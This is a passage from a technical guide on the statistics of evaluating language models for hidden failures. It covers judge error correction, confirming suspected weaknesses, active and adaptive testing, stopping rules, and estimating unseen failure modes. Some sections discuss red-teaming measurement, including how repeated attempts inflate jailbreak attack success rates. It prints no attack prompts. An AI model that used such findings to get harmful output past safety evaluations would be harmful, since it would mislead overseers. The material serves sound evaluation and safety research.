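The advantage was smaller in a second test, which used the same 313 requests as Angell and colleagues. When Qwen had no safety instructions, the top tenth of the apparently safe requests contained 3 of its 21 hidden failures by one definition of failure and 2 of 16 by another. These counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

Failure rates also depend on *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Broadwater and Broadwater used a temperature of 0.2, which keeps answers fairly predictable, while Angell and colleagues used 1.0. An evaluator who wants to know what users will encounter should sample at the product's temperature.

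The counts of hidden failures also depend on the judge model. One author marked 200 answers without seeing its labels, and the two agreed on 80% of them. The judge flagged 90 answers, 17 of which the author considered acceptable, and missed 23 of the 96 answers that the author counted as failures. Flagged answers were much more common in this sample than in the full runs, so these error rates don't apply directly to the rest of the data.

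Even a small rate of false alarms matters when one flagged answer is enough to count a prompt as failing. If the judge wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, about 14% of perfectly safe prompts would appear to have a hidden failure after 150 answers. The study reports 16% for Qwen. Random false alarms were probably rarer than one in 1,000, since only 3.8% of Gemma's apparently safe prompts had a flagged answer. With 10,000 answers per prompt, though, even one false alarm in 10,000 good answers would make 63% of safe prompts appear to fail. Repeated errors by the judge on one kind of prompt could also distort the ranking, as they can distort the results of a surrogate model or a bandit.

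## How many fresh tests confirm and measure a suspected weakness?

Every search described so far ends with a list of suspected weaknesses, such as topics or prompts on which the target model did badly. The probes that found a suspected weakness are a poor measure of how serious it is, because the search selected it for its bad results on those same probes.

### Why the worst topic looks worse than it is

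Suppose the travel agency's model fails 10% of questions on each of 50 topics, and an evaluator runs ten probes per topic. Any one topic has only a 7% chance of showing three or more failures. The chance that at least one of the 50 topics does so is

$$1-(1-0.0702)^{50} \approx 0.97.$$

There is a 47% chance that at least one topic has a measured failure rate of 40% or more. On average, the highest measured rate is about 35%, although that topic has the same true rate as every other topic.

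Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*. A version of it affects bidders at auctions, where the winner is usually someone who overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

Real weaknesses also tend to look worse in the search than they are. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. They recorded ten yes-or-no properties of each question, used half the questions to find properties associated with errors, and checked the findings on the other half. Questions that needed a long chain of lookups had an error rate 67 percentage points higher than the rest in the first half, but 48 points higher in the second. The next two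 largest differences also shrank, from 55 to 42 points and from 44 to 34, while the three smallest grew.

Huang and colleagues report failure rates of up to 90% for PROBELLM, but these also come from the search's own probes. They show how well the search worked, not how often the model fails on any one weakness.

### Describe the weakness, then write new tests

To fix this, the evaluator describes the suspected weakness in words and tests that description on questions not used in the search. For the travel model, the description might be "leaves out 29 February when counting nights in a leap year". A generator then writes new questions that fit the description. Before running them, the evaluator decides how many to run and how many failures will count as confirmation.

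If a model fails 10% of questions overall and the search suggests it fails 40% on one topic, 20 fresh tests are enough to check, counting five or more failures as confirmation. A topic with a true failure rate of 40% reaches that threshold 95% of the time, while one with a true rate of 10% reaches it only 4% of the time. Smaller differences need far more tests, with about 135 needed to tell 20% from 10% equally reliably.

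Twenty tests can confirm a weakness, but they measure it only roughly. Eight failures in 20 give a failure rate of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way takes about 370 tests.

Tests that fall just outside the description, such as the same questions about 2027, also help by showing whether the description is too broad. PROBELLM similarly uses nearby successes to mark where a failure mode ends.

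Many plausible descriptions don't survive this kind of check. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used it to find out how a change to a model had affected its behaviour:

1. For each group of related prompts, a language model read about 20 pairs of answers, one from each version of the model, and described a difference in words.
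2. Another model read the description and some new answers, without knowing which version had written them, and scored how well each answer fitted.
3. The description passed if the scores separated the two versions reliably.

In one large change, a developer had retrained Llama 3.1 8B on another model's written reasoning. About 108 of 135 descriptions passed on one set of prompts and 25 of 50 on another. After a narrower change, which edited particular facts in a model, only about 41 of 135 passed on the first set.

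A description can pass and still fail to identify the cause. In a separate experiment, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, so they knew the right description. Nearly 99% of the descriptions passed, but only 65% named the persona. The others mostly described related but vaguer traits.

Testing many suspects brings the selection problem back on a smaller scale. If each false suspect has a 4% chance of passing, ten of them have a 34% chance of producing at least one false confirmation. The usual fix is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which uses the *p-value* of each suspect, meaning the chance of a result at least this bad if nothing is wrong. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

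$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

then confirms the first $k$ suspects. With $q = 0.05$ and independent tests, at most 5% of the confirmed weaknesses will be false on average.

Repantis and colleagues measured how much checking a pattern on fresh questions reduces false findings. They shuffled the errors among the questions, so that any pattern they found had to be false, and repeated this 50,000 times. With 41 candidate properties and $q = 0.1$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure alone found a pattern 4.6% of the time. When the pattern also had to appear in fresh questions, this fell to 1.4%. Their own method, which sets its threshold by comparing real properties with shuffled ones, did worse, at 23% without the fresh check and 8.5% with it.

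Strict checks also miss real weaknesses, so a suspected weakness that fails a small check may still be real. With 75 questions for finding a pattern and 75 for checking it, the shuffling method confirmed a true difference of ten points only 4% of the time. The difference had to be about 37 points for the method to confirm it in 80% of simulations.

### When the judge is wrong

Fresh tests don't remove the judge's mistakes. Suppose the target model fails 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of good answers. In 1,000 answers, this gives:

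| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 failures | 18 | 2 |
| 980 good answers | 49 | 931 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged answers (27%) are real failures. The measured failure rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can correct the rate. Let $s$ be the share of failures that the judge catches and $a$ the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the share of answers flagged is

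$$p = s\theta + a(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-a}{s-a}.$$

In the example, this gives $(0.067-0.05)/(0.9-0.05) = 0.02$, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to failure rates.

To measure $s$ and $a$, people have to mark some of the answers themselves. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty that remains. In the notation used here, it is

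$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(s-a)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right],$$

where the judge marks $n$ answers, and people mark $m_0$ good answers and $m_1$ failures. When failures are rare, the term for false alarms is far larger than the term for missed failures. If people mark 100 good answers, it alone contributes a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the 2% rate being measured. Bringing this down to half a point takes about 2,500 marked answers. Lee and colleagues suggest marking about ten answers of each type first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

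For rare failures, having a person read every flagged answer often takes less work. The example has only 67 flagged answers, and reading them removes all the false alarms. The 18 that remain give a failure rate of 1.8%, which is slightly too low because the judge missed two failures.

Corrections can be badly wrong when they use too few marked answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether models recommend items that exist in a catalogue. For films, it estimated one of the judge's error rates from only three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The judge's error rate also ranged from 2% for films to 22% for Amazon products, so a correction measured on one subject may not suit another.

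When a judge that misses most failures flags nothing, the evaluator learns almost nothing about the true failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), for example, reports on a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as $s$ gets close to $a$, and that evaluators can reuse the two error rates for a new target model only if the judge treats both models' answers alike.

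### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong reference answer from the generator has the same effect as a false alarm by the judge. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong. If the model answers those questions correctly and fails 2% of the others, 72% of the recorded failures are false.

Repeating a test doesn't expose a wrong answer key, because the key produces the same false failure every time, which makes the failure look unusually reliable. If a search generates variants of failed questions, the generator may also repeat its mistake in each variant.

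Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks to find wrong answer keys. They looked for questions on which stronger models agreed with the key less often than weaker models did. GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong key. It decided after reading the judgments of several strong models, so this figure partly measures agreement among models.

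A much simpler method did almost as well. When Land and Bikel ranked questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, 91.5% of the top 200 had a wrong key. An evaluator can adapt this to fresh tests by giving each question the target model fails to a few other strong models, without the key. If they give the same answer as the target model, a person should check the key.

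Some of the errors came from rules that checked a surface feature, such as an answer's format. Others were copied unchanged from an older benchmark into newer ones, so searches that start from existing questions could inherit them. In a third group, no single answer was clearly best.

### When two failure rates can be compared

Evaluators often want to know whether a weakness is worse in one model than another, or whether one search method works better than another. In red teaming, they usually compare *attack success rates*, the share of harmful requests for which a method gets the target model to comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these comparisons are meaningless. A comparison is sound only if both rates describe quantities that make sense to compare and measure them accurately.

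In one published comparison, one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method was credited with a success on a request if any of 392 attempts got a harmful answer, whereas the second was judged on a single answer per request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each of 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with no attack method. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The judges differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent success of such methods could come from repetition.

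A judge's errors can also make equally safe models look different. Suppose two models both comply with half of the harmful requests, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good answers, the measured failure rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its good answers, the measured rate is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for every target model.

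The test questions may not match the stated weakness either. An earlier study listed ten requests as examples of prohibited political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues compared them with the policy and found only one request where complying would clearly break it. Seven were borderline and two were acceptable.

This argument also applies to confirming a weakness in a new version of a model. The old and new versions need the same fresh questions and the same number of attempts per question. The argument doesn't apply to an evaluator who only wants to show that a failure exists, since one genuine example is enough.

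### Choosing which answers to label

If people have to mark answers, the number of *labels*, or trusted verdicts, may matter more than the number of probes. Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced *active testing* in 2021 to estimate a model's average error from fewer labels. The method uses a surrogate model to predict the target model's error on each question, and is more likely to pick questions with large predicted errors.

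Picking hard questions more often would make the average error look too high, so active testing reweights the results. Importance sampling does the same for rare answers. If the pool has $N$ questions and the evaluator can afford $M$ labels, the weight for the question picked at step $m$ is

$$v_m = 1 - \frac{(N-M)\,(k_m-1)}{(N-m)\,k_m},$$

where $k_m$ is the question's chance of being picked divided by the average chance among the questions still left. The estimate is the average of each error multiplied by its weight. With 1,000 questions and 100 labels, a first question that was five times as likely as average to be picked gets a weight of 0.28. One that was only a fifth as likely gets 4.6. If every question has an equal chance, all the weights are 1.

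The original method retrained the surrogate after each new label, which is impractical with a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, 2025) instead gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated it. They found that a model with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of one with 70 billion.

On four text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, this reduced the squared error of the estimate by 32% compared with random choice. The squared error from a random sample is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the method needs roughly a third fewer labels for the same accuracy. Berrada and colleagues also tried filling in the surrogate's predictions for unlabelled questions, as ProEval does, but with such a simple surrogate this was usually less accurate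 than reweighting.

Random choice did better than active testing in one case because of wrong labels. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was both target and surrogate on the film reviews, active testing kept picking reviews on which the model was confident but disagreed with the label. Berrada and colleagues checked the 45 reviews with the largest errors and found that 75% of them were mislabeled. The problem disappeared when they removed 136 reviews with large errors. The smaller surrogate had worked well without removing any reviews.

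### Spreading labels by expected variability

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tested two adaptations of the reweighting method on models that write out their answers rather than choose from a short list, as in classification tasks. Neither adaptation beat uniform random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The trouble came from questions that were easy for the surrogate but hard for the target model. The program is unlikely to pick such a question, so it gives the question a large weight when it does, and this distorts the estimate.

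Their alternative, published in May 2026, sorts the questions into groups and samples at random within each group. In *Neyman allocation*, the number of labels for group $h$ is

$$m_h \propto N_h\,\sigma_h,$$

where $N_h$ is the number of questions in the group and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviation of their scores. A group that the model nearly always passes needs few labels because its results hardly vary. Here is how 100 labels would be split between two groups:

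| Group | Questions | Failure rate | Standard deviation | Labels in proportion to size | Labels by Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 2% | 0.14 | 80 | 53 |
| Hard | 200 | 50% | 0.50 | 20 | 47 |

The evaluator averages each group separately and weights the averages by group size, so the extra labels on hard questions don't raise the estimate. Compared with choosing 100 labels at random from the whole pool, dividing the labels among the groups in proportion to their size reduces the variance by 36%, and Neyman allocation reduces it by 56%.

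In practice nobody knows the standard deviations in advance, so Liu and colleagues had a smaller model answer every question ten times and used the variation in its answers as a guide. They put the questions it always answered the same way in one group and divided the rest into four groups by how much the answers varied. They also added a constant to each group's estimated variability so that no question is more than about 1.7 times as likely to get a label as any other.

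This table shows how many labels each method needed for the same accuracy:

| Benchmark | Uniform sampling | Liu and colleagues' method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15% |

The percentages leave out the smaller model's work. On MMLU-Pro, it had to answer 12,032 questions ten times each to save 74 labels. At the earlier price of 0.03 cents per short call, that would cost about $36, or 49 cents for each label saved. This is worth paying if experts do the marking, but not if a program can check the answers.

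### Scoring a model like an exam candidate

Exam designers shorten tests with *item response theory*, which estimates a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions they get right. In its three-parameter version, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P_i(\theta) = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, not the failure rate as before. The question's difficulty is $b_i$, and its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones, is $a_i$. The chance of guessing the right answer is $c_i$, which the two-parameter version leaves out. For example, suppose a question has four options, so that $c = 0.25$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$. A model with ability 0 answers it correctly 45% of the time, and a model with ability 2 does so 80% of the time.

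*Adaptive testing* uses this formula to pick each question. The evaluator learns little from very easy or very hard questions, because the result is nearly certain beforehand. In the two-parameter version, a question's information is $a_i^2 P_i(1-P_i)$, which is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks one of the most informative questions left. It stops when the standard error is small enough.

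*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) calibrated five benchmarks on the answers of more than 3,000 models. Its adaptive tests needed 30 to 89 questions per benchmark, compared with thousands in some of the full versions. A comparison with 100 random questions shows that most of that reduction is possible without adaptation. The errors below are the average differences, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy.

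| Benchmark | Questions in adaptive test | Error of adaptive test | Error of 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 70 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 48 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 41 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Adaptive selection therefore needed 30% to 59% fewer questions than a random sample of 100 to estimate a failure rate. Its advantage was clearer in estimating ability itself. On HellaSwag, the error in ability was 0.157 with 41 adaptive questions and 0.240 with 100 random ones. The calibration was also less accurate for newer models. On another benchmark, the error in ability was 0.084 for models similar to those used in the calibration and 0.126 for models released later.

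*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) tested 38 models with 2,815 questions from a Chinese medical exam. The difficulty figures came from more than 40,000 medical students, so no earlier models had to answer the questions. The adaptive test used an average of 37 questions, and its ability scores correlated at 0.988 with scores from the full set. In simulations, adaptive selection needed 58 questions to reach the precision that random selection reached with 89.

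The best models needed the longest tests. OpenAI's o1 needed 73 questions, while some mid-range models needed only 23, probably because the exam had few questions hard enough for o1.

Zheng and colleagues also report that the short test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full one. This is surprising, because some models should have changed places by chance. Each ability score had a standard error of about 0.3, and about half of the neighbouring pairs were less than 0.05 apart.

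### Why one ability score doesn't locate a weakness

The formula assumes that two models with the same ability have the same chance of answering any given question. A specific weakness breaks that assumption. The travel model might get every leap-year question wrong and still have a high ability score, because such questions are a small part of the test. If they make up 2% of the questions, a test of 37 questions chosen without regard to subject has a 47% chance of including none.

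Leaving out easy questions can also hide weaknesses. Li and colleagues removed questions that more than 95% of models answered correctly, since these do little to distinguish models. But if the target model fails a question that nearly all others pass, that is strong evidence of an unusual weakness. Zheng and colleagues caution that models sometimes answer complex medical questions correctly while lacking basic safety knowledge, and a test that moves quickly to harder questions may never check the basics.

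Item response theory is more useful for this purpose when the evaluator compares its predictions with the results on each topic. Land and Bikel fitted a separate ability score for every model on each group of questions. *Reward models*, which developers train to predict the answers people prefer, did better than their own average on tests of preference and worse on mathematics, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 on the ability scale. A topic on which a model scores far below its overall ability is a good candidate for fresh tests.

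### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator who keeps testing until the failure rate looks high enough to report will often stop after a chance run of failures. Stopping when the estimate is precise, whether the rate is high or low, is safer. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), published in August for the UK AI Security Institute, sets out such a rule.

The rule uses a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, given the results and some starting assumptions. By default, testing stops when the 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide. The program applies one limit to repeated answers to a single question and another to the whole group of questions. If the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking, a fallback rule ends the test.

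Pilditch tried the rule on nine evaluations, each with about 200 questions and ten answers per question. The rule would have saved between 57% and 97% of the roughly 2,000 trials in each. The shortened runs gave scores within 0.6 points of the full runs on average, and the largest difference was 2.2 points. Savings were greatest for scores on a continuous scale, because each score carries more information than a pass or a fail.

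For yes-or-no results, the savings ranged from 59% to 84%, so even the shortest run took about 320 trials. An evaluator who had planned only one answer to each of 200 questions would probably have saved nothing. Pilditch acknowledges that smaller designs leave less room for early stopping.

The stopped runs may also be less precise than the five-point limit suggests. On a science test where the model scored about 50%, testing stopped after roughly 800 trials. An interval five points wide at that score requires about 1,900 independent trials, so the fallback rule probably ended the run. In simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An evaluator should therefore report the final interval as well as the limit.

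Rates near zero need extra care because a run of identical results quickly produces a narrow interval. If all rates are considered equally likely at the start, 68 passes in a row narrow the 97% interval to less than five points. Yet a model that fails 1% of the time has a 50% chance of passing 68 tests in a row. When the estimated score is below 1%, Pilditch's program therefore treats the interval as five times its actual width. In the same simplified calculation, testing would then continue for 348 passes, and a model that fails 1% of the time would have a 3% chance of passing them all.

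This safeguard wasn't active in any of the nine evaluations because the lowest score was about 5%. By default, it protects against missing rare successes, such as a dangerous ability that a model shows once in a hundred attempts. An evaluator looking for rare failures should record each failure as 1 and each pass as 0, so that the safeguard applies to failures instead.

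## How can one tell what the search has missed?

An evaluator can estimate how much a search has missed by counting how often each known failure mode turned up. The estimate's reliability depends mostly on how the search chose its probes. Fresh tests can confirm the weaknesses that the search found, but they can't reveal those it never reached.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose a model passes all $n$ probes in a random sample. If its failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still gives a clean result 5% of the time is

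$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3. After 300 clean probes, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows a thousand failures a day in a service that answers a million questions.

The bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. For the travel agency's model, 300 correct answers about flight delays are no evidence that it handles leap years correctly. Repeated answers to one prompt give a bound for that prompt alone. In the experiment by Broadwater and Broadwater, Qwen gave no unsafe answers to 4,140 of the prompts in 150 attempts at each, but any one of those prompts could still have a failure rate of up to 2%.

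The bound also holds only if the judge catches every failure. If it catches only a share $s$ of them, the bound rises to $3/(sn)$. With a judge that catches a fifth of failures, 300 clean results show only that the failure rate is below about 5%.

### Failure modes that appeared only once

Now suppose that 200 random probes of the travel model produce 30 failures in 12 failure modes. Five of the modes appeared once, three appeared twice, and the other four appeared 3, 4, 5 and 7 times. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next probe reveals a new mode is

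$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{5}{200} = 2.5\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of modes seen exactly once.

This works because the order of a random sample is arbitrary, so any of the 200 probes could have come last. The last probe would have revealed a new failure mode only if no other probe had shown that mode, which is true of five of the 200. The next probe should have about the same chance of revealing a new one. Among the 30 failures, five were the only one of their kind, so roughly one in six future failures will belong to a mode that nobody has seen yet.

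I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his work with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park.

The estimate is rough when the sample is small. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a bound that holds whatever the mix of common and rare items. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the true chance $U$ satisfies

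$$|U-\hat U| \le \frac1n + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

For 200 probes and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.36, which guarantees only that the chance of a new mode is below about 39%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 257,000 probes.

The error is usually much smaller than this worst case. The standard error is approximately $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, where $f_2$ is the number of modes seen twice, which gives 1.7 percentage points here. A realistic range for the travel model is therefore almost zero to about 6%.

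Because a language model's answers vary, a single test on a topic doesn't reveal much either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to situations with too few examples as well as those with none.

### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists have a similar problem when they collect insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to *fuzzers*, programs that test other software with millions of automatically generated inputs. Each input is like a captured insect, and the behaviour that it triggers is its species. Böhme used the methods to estimate three things:

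- *Residual risk*: the chance that the next input exposes an undiscovered fault. The Good–Turing estimate for new behaviour of any kind serves as an upper limit.
- *Total number of species*: how many kinds of behaviour the fuzzer could eventually reach.
- *Return on further testing*: how many new kinds a given number of extra inputs should reveal.

For the second, he used the *Chao1 estimator*, which for large samples is

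$$\hat S = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where $S$ is the number of species found so far. For the travel model, it gives $12 + 25/6$, or about 16 failure modes. Let $\hat f_0 = \hat S - S$ be the number still missing. The estimated chance that a single probe reveals any particular one of them is

$$q = \frac{f_1}{f_1 + n\hat f_0},$$

so the expected number found after $m$ more probes is $\hat S - \hat f_0(1-q)^m$.

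Another 200 random probes should therefore bring the total from 12 to about 15.

In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a library that decodes images. Each possible path through the library's code counted as a species.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
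| Expected wait for the next one | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |

The counts of rare paths were a better guide than the time since the last discovery. Someone relying on that time might have stopped at 12 hours and continued at 24, when they should have done the opposite.

The estimated totals were less reliable. At 24 hours, AFL had found roughly 5,100 paths, and the formula implied a total of about 5,200. By the end of a week, AFL had found 5,392. Chao1 is a lower bound, because a sample contains little information about species much rarer than any it includes. Böhme compares this to surveying the world's rainforests without visiting Madagascar, where many species live nowhere else. If none of the travel model's 200 questions is in Hindi, we can't tell from the counts how many failure modes occur only in Hindi.

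Eight of the formula's 11 predictions of how much of the library's code AFL would run were within one percentage point of the actual figure. The largest error came at ten minutes, when the formula predicted that the share would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% over the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%.

Estimates of unseen items can also change how models rank, as they did when *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimated how many mathematical theorems language models have learned, including theorems that hadn't appeared in their answers.

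### Comparing two independent searches

A second approach needs only two lists of findings. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one search finds $n_1 = 20$ failure modes, another finds $n_2 = 15$, and $m = 10$ appear on both lists. The second search found half of the first one's modes. If it also found half of all modes, there must be

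$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20\times15}{10} = 30.$$

Together the searches found 25 weaknesses, so about five are missing. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives Chapman's version of the estimate for small counts, which adds one to each of the three counts before the calculation and subtracts one from the result. Here the estimated total is $21\times16/11-1$, or about 29.5, with a standard error of about 3.4, so any total from 25 to 36 is plausible.

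The same paper explains that, since the work of Eick and colleagues, researchers have used this method to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a piece of software. Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 reviews but couldn't check their estimates, because nobody knew the true number of defects.

The calculation assumes that the second search is no more likely to find the modes the first one found than to find any others. Two language models asked to write hard questions tend to produce the same ideas, so the overlap is too large and the estimated total too low. Suppose there are 40 modes, and each search has an 80% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones but only a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. Each search then finds 18 on average, with 13 in common, and the estimated total is about 25. If neither search could find the hard ones, the estimate would be 20,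 the number of easy modes.

The estimate can also be too high. If the evaluator tells the second search to avoid what the first one found, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. False failures also inflate it. If three of the second search's 15 modes are mistakes by the judge, the estimate should be $20\times12/10 = 24$ instead of 30.

The two searches should therefore differ as much as possible. For example, one could use tests written by a model and the other could collect users' complaints. PROBELLM's findings and the benchmark failures it starts from would be a poor pair, because the findings depend on those failures.

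### The count depends on the grouping

An ecologist can usually consult an agreed list of species, but an evaluator has to decide which failures are of the same kind. Even ecologists find such grouping hard. Böhme cites a study in which experts were right only 60% of the time about whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee.

Here are three ways of grouping the travel model's 30 failures:

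| Grouping | Modes found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next probe is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 18 | 11 | 4 | 5.5% | 33 |
| Medium | 12 | 5 | 3 | 2.5% | 16 |
| Coarse | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% | 6 or 7 |

None of these is wrong, but an evaluator should choose the level of detail before counting, preferably by asking which failures a developer would fix together.

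Automatic clustering causes a further problem because HDBSCAN, the method PROBELLM uses, never forms a group of one. No mode can then appear exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is always zero. HDBSCAN left about 150 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 400 failures ungrouped. Counting each of those as its own mode would raise the estimate to about 30% over 500 tests. Someone would have to read the ungrouped failures to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

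### When the search learns from its results

All these formulas assume that the chance of hitting each failure mode stays the same throughout. An adaptive search changes those chances on purpose.

If the evaluator follows up the travel model's five one-off failures with three variants of each question, and the model fails at least one variant of each, then every failure mode found so far has appeared at least twice. The Good–Turing estimate falls from 2.5% to zero, although the search hasn't explored anywhere new. A search that rejects every test resembling an earlier one inflates the estimate instead, because nearly every failure mode it finds appears only once. Böhme says his framework doesn't apply to tools that design every test to reach something new.

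A fuzzer that builds on inputs which reached new code can seem to have found nearly everything when it hasn't. About six hours into one AFL run, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000 when the fuzzer suddenly began to find many more. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. Someone who trusts the estimates may stop too early, because reaching the intended level of safety could take a run orders of magnitude longer.

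They proposed two corrections. The *Reset* estimator counts only the one-off discoveries made since the fuzzer last changed its set of starting inputs. The *Mean Local* estimator makes a separate Good–Turing estimate for each starting input, then averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested the Reset and Mean Local estimates on eight programs. Reset was at least a hundred times too low on every program. Mean Local was about 70 times too high on average, partly because it gives a very high value to starting inputs that the fuzzer hasn't used yet. An estimate that is too high wastes time, but one too low can lead someone to declare a system safe too early.

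Lee and Böhme also corrected for cases where one test reveals several new things at once. In their example, the 100th run of a program enters a new region and raises the number of one-off discoveries from 4 to 1,021. Good–Turing then gives a probability of 10.2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Their estimator counts the runs that contain a one-off discovery instead of the discoveries, which gives 3 in 100.

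The same thing can happen when one long agent run exposes several failure modes. If the five one-off modes in a sample of 200 runs all came from a single run, the corrected estimate is 0.5% instead of 2.5%.

This correction cut the median error to about a fifth for non-adaptive fuzzers. For adaptive fuzzers, estimates were still about 33 times too high on average, even when the correction was combined with Mean Local. All this work is on programs that can run thousands of tests a second, and it gives little reason to trust an estimate from a few hundred adaptive probes of a language model.

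One can also weight each discovery by one over the probability that the search would pick it, much as importance sampling does. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, points to methods of this general kind that ecologists use for rare species clustered in a few places. A bandit algorithm that picks topics randomly can record these probabilities, but they are usually unknown for questions that a generator makes up in response to earlier failures.

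### Keeping some probes random

A simpler solution is to set aside part of the budget for random probes from a source that resembles ordinary use, and run them after the adaptive search. The evaluator then counts how many reveal a failure mode missing from the search's list, without having to assume anything about how the search worked.

Suppose 800 adaptive probes are followed by 200 random ones. The model fails 30 of the random probes, and 27 of those failures belong to modes already on the list. The search has therefore covered about 90% of ordinary failures, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 98%. The other 3 failures belong to new modes, so the chance that an ordinary question reveals a new mode is about $3/200$, or 1.5%, with an interval from 0.3% to 4.3%. If none of the 200 had revealed a new mode, the $3/n$ bound would put that chance below 1.5%.

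If the evaluator instead uses the random probes to start the search, the failures they find are already on the list, so this count is meaningless. The Good–Turing estimate still works as long as it uses only the random probes, not the follow-ups.

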